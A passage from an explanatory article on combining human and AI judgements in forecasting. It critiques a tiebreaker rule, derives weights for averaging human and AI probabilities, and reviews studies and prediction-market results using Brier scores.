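The rule therefore lets through more of the AI's mistakes than ordinary advice does. It still does better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases and people who received its advice failed to use many of its corrections. The researchers estimate that the rule gained 10.4 points where the AI was right and lost 11.9 where it was wrong. At those rates, it would only match ordinary advice if the AI were right about 53% of the time.

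Tiebreakers were only slightly better than advised people at telling good AI answers from bad ones. They sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 18 points. For advised people, the figures were 34% and 20%, a gap of 14 points. The larger difference was that tiebreakers sided with the AI about twice as often. On these rounded averages, following the AI in every disagreement would have worked as well as using a tiebreaker.

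Tiebreakers did worse than a coin toss when the AI was wrong because people and AI tend to fail on the same hard cases. The worked example assumed independent errors, so the tiebreaker was right 70% of the time whether or not the AI was right. With the observed rates of 71% when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, the rule's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 79.6%, slightly below the AI's 80%.

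### Doubts about the comparison

The rule needed a second person to break ties in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while an advised person worked alone. A fairer test would give the advised person a colleague too. For example, both people could see the AI's answer, and the second would decide only if the first still disagreed with it. With the accuracies in the worked example, and people who follow opposing advice as often as those in the datasets, this arrangement would be right 83% of the time and need the second person in 27% of cases. That is as accurate as the tiebreaker rule and takes less work, so much of the rule's advantage may come from the extra person and not from keeping the judgements separate. Berger and colleagues did not compare the rule with anything like this.

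Nobody in these datasets worked under the rule. The researchers built the pairs afterwards from existing answers, so the "tiebreakers" did not know that anyone had disagreed. A real tiebreaker might guess why she had been given a case and take more care, or assume that the AI was probably right.

The average gain also depends heavily on one dataset. The rearrest predictions make up more than half of the cases and show a gain of 5.8 points. If each of the ten datasets counted equally, the average would be 3.4 points. Rearrest is the only one of the ten tasks that involves prediction, so its result is more relevant to forecasters, but the participants were lay people and the AI was right only 67% of the time.

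In three datasets, the advised people had recorded their own answer first and then revised it, so these compare independent aggregation with recording first:

| Task | Participants | Gain of the rule over recording first (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting rearrest | Lay people | 5.8 |
| Detecting fake videos | Lay people | 4.6 |
| Judging skin lesions | Dermatologists | 4.7 (could be chance) |

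Recording a judgement had not stopped these people from underusing the AI. The original rearrest study also had a group that saw the prediction first. Berger and colleagues left that group out, so their results don't show which order was better.

The rule helped skilled people least. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI, it beat AI advice by 8 points for the least accurate third and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third. The gain also depended heavily on the tiebreaker's skill. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, people would have done better with AI advice, but when she came from the most accurate third, even the best performers gained 5.6 points. An organisation with one excellent forecaster might therefore reserve her for settling disagreements.

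*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests the rule on geopolitical forecasts. One dataset has 52 questions from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, answered by 111 people who had not seen a model's forecasts. The other has 422 questions from ForecastBench, answered by 500 members of the public and a 2024 language model. The rule beat a majority vote of three people by about 10 points on the first and 4.5 on the second. It was less accurate than the AI alone on both datasets and on the paper's four others. For forecasting questions, the paper does not compare the rule with giving people AI advice.

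To apply the rule, the researchers counted every human forecast above 50% as a yes and every one below it as a no. For the AI's forecasts, they used whichever cut-off made the rule most accurate. Reducing forecasts to yes or no discards most of the information in them. If the analyst says 40%, the AI says 95% and a colleague says 45%, the rule produces a forecast that the bank will not cut its rate, even though the average of the three is 60%.

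### Combining probabilities

When forecasts are probabilities, an organisation can save both estimates and combine them with a formula, so it doesn't need a tiebreaker. A plain average of the analyst's 40% and the AI's 70% is 55%. If the AI's estimate is given the ideal weight of 0.83 from the first worked example, the combined forecast would be 65%. The analyst still records her judgement first, but it goes straight into the combined forecast, so she can't hold on to it when the AI disagrees. The AI must not see her estimate either, because language models shift towards a view they have been shown.

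A weight based on past results requires a record of questions on which both gave separate estimates. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the weight that minimises the average Brier score. Applied to a record of past questions, with outcomes coded as 1 or 0, it is

weight on AI = sum of (AI − human) × (outcome − human) / sum of (AI − human)²

The AI earns a high weight if, when it disagrees with the human, it is usually on the side of the outcome. A less accurate AI can therefore still deserve some weight. Here are four invented questions:

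| Analyst | AI | Event happened? | (AI − analyst) × (outcome − analyst) | (AI − analyst)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 70% | Yes | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 50% | No | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 50% | No | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 60% | Yes | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The weight is 0.14/0.18, or 0.78. If the first event had not happened, the weight would be −0.89, which would move the forecast away from the AI's estimate. Because one outcome can reverse the result, four questions are too few to set the weight. Tiwari and colleagues' system leaves the existing forecast unchanged until it has 150 results to learn from. Until an organisation has a long record, a plain average is safer, provided the human and the AI are about equally accurate. The latest Metaculus contests suggest that this is now true of professional forecasters and the best AI systems.

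### How well combined forecasts have done

In an early study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts. The models became 17% to 28% more accurate, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Like people, the models did not make full use of the advice.

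Tiwari and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, with 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical method. They added forecasts from four fairly weak language models that could not search for news. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, still improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar but could have been due to chance.

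The models helped most where few people had taken part. Their average weight was 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the gain was close to zero. An analyst working alone is more like a market with few participants than one with many, so an AI might help her more than these averages suggest, though the study did not test individual forecasters.

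The same study gives the most direct evidence for keeping judgements separate. When the researchers showed the models the existing forecast before asking for their own, the models' forecasts became more accurate. But they also became more like the existing forecast, and the maximum gain from combining the two fell by about half. The same could happen to an analyst who reads the AI's estimate before making her own.

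Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, also found that, on a difficult set of questions, combining their AI system's forecasts with market prices gave more accurate forecasts than either alone, even though the system was less accurate than the market.

Combining judgements does not always help, however. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) reports that the mixture of a prediction market and an established combination of flu models with the best Brier score gave the market no weight. In the start-up forecasting contest of *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), an average of the best human and the best language model was less accurate than that model alone. This is a harder standard than an organisation faces when it chooses a system, because nobody could have known beforehand which of the 20 models would come first.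 Adding weak forecasters can also reduce accuracy. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer contest, a team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### Markets where people and algorithms trade together

A prediction market can also combine human and machine judgement, but the two are not separate because everyone sees the price. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran such markets in April 2023 for *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. In total, 97 researchers traded contracts on whether 30 published findings, five from each of six fields, would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. In the hybrid markets, researchers traded alongside algorithms trained on 402 earlier repeat studies.

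The hybrid markets had a lower average error than algorithms trading alone in four fields and a higher one in two. In economics, sociology and psychology there were also markets with only human traders, which makes it possible to compare trading together with averaging two separate prices. These are one-sided Brier scores, worked out from the published closing prices for those 15 findings:

| Forecast | Average score |
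| --- | --- |
| Algorithms only | 0.262 |
| Hybrid market | 0.258 |
| Humans only | 0.244 |
| Plain average of the two separate markets | 0.239 |
| 50% every time | 0.250 |

The plain average did best, but 15 findings are far too few to show which method is best, and none of the scores is much better than forecasting 50% every time would earn. The algorithms were also simple by today's standards. At most, the result gives no reason to prefer a market that mixes people and machines over averaging their separate forecasts.

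### Private information and obvious errors

With a fixed formula, nobody can adjust for what is unusual about a question. An analyst's estimate gets its usual weight even when she has attended a private briefing and it deserves more. Obvious mistakes also go uncorrected. Suppose the AI gives a 95% chance of a rate cut because it relied on a press release from the wrong country's central bank, and the analyst's 40% is correct. A plain average gives 67.5%, which adds 0.076 to the expected one-sided Brier score. If she had seen the AI's reasoning, she could have spotted the mistake in seconds and ignored its forecast.

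Taking the median of several estimates gives some protection against a single extreme estimate. If a colleague adds an estimate of 45%, the median of the three is 45%, while the average is 60%. For probabilities, the median is the closest equivalent of the tiebreaker rule, and it has a similar weakness. If two people both miss something that the AI's estimate reflects, their estimates can still outvote it.

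Another option is to show the analyst the AI's reasoning after both estimates are saved, and to remove the AI's estimate only if she can name a factual error, such as the wrong country or an outdated figure. She could also report information the AI lacked and propose an adjustment for it. These removals and adjustments need checking, because people tend to make too many, as the demand planners did.

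An averaged forecast can also be awkward to use. If a minister asks why the chance is 55%, the analyst has to defend a number that neither she nor the AI proposed. Under the tiebreaker rule, at least one person always agrees with the final decision. Berger and colleagues count this as an advantage where the law or the public expects a human to be responsible.

An organisation that already has its forecasters record first can try averaging with little extra work. It has each forecaster's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the forecaster's revised estimate, and it can average the first two without telling anyone. After a few hundred questions, it can compare the Brier scores of the averages and the revised estimates. If the revised estimates score better, the forecasters' decisions about how far to follow the AI are improving on a simple average. If the averages score better, the organisation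 would get more accurate forecasts by averaging the first estimates with the AI's than by having forecasters revise them.
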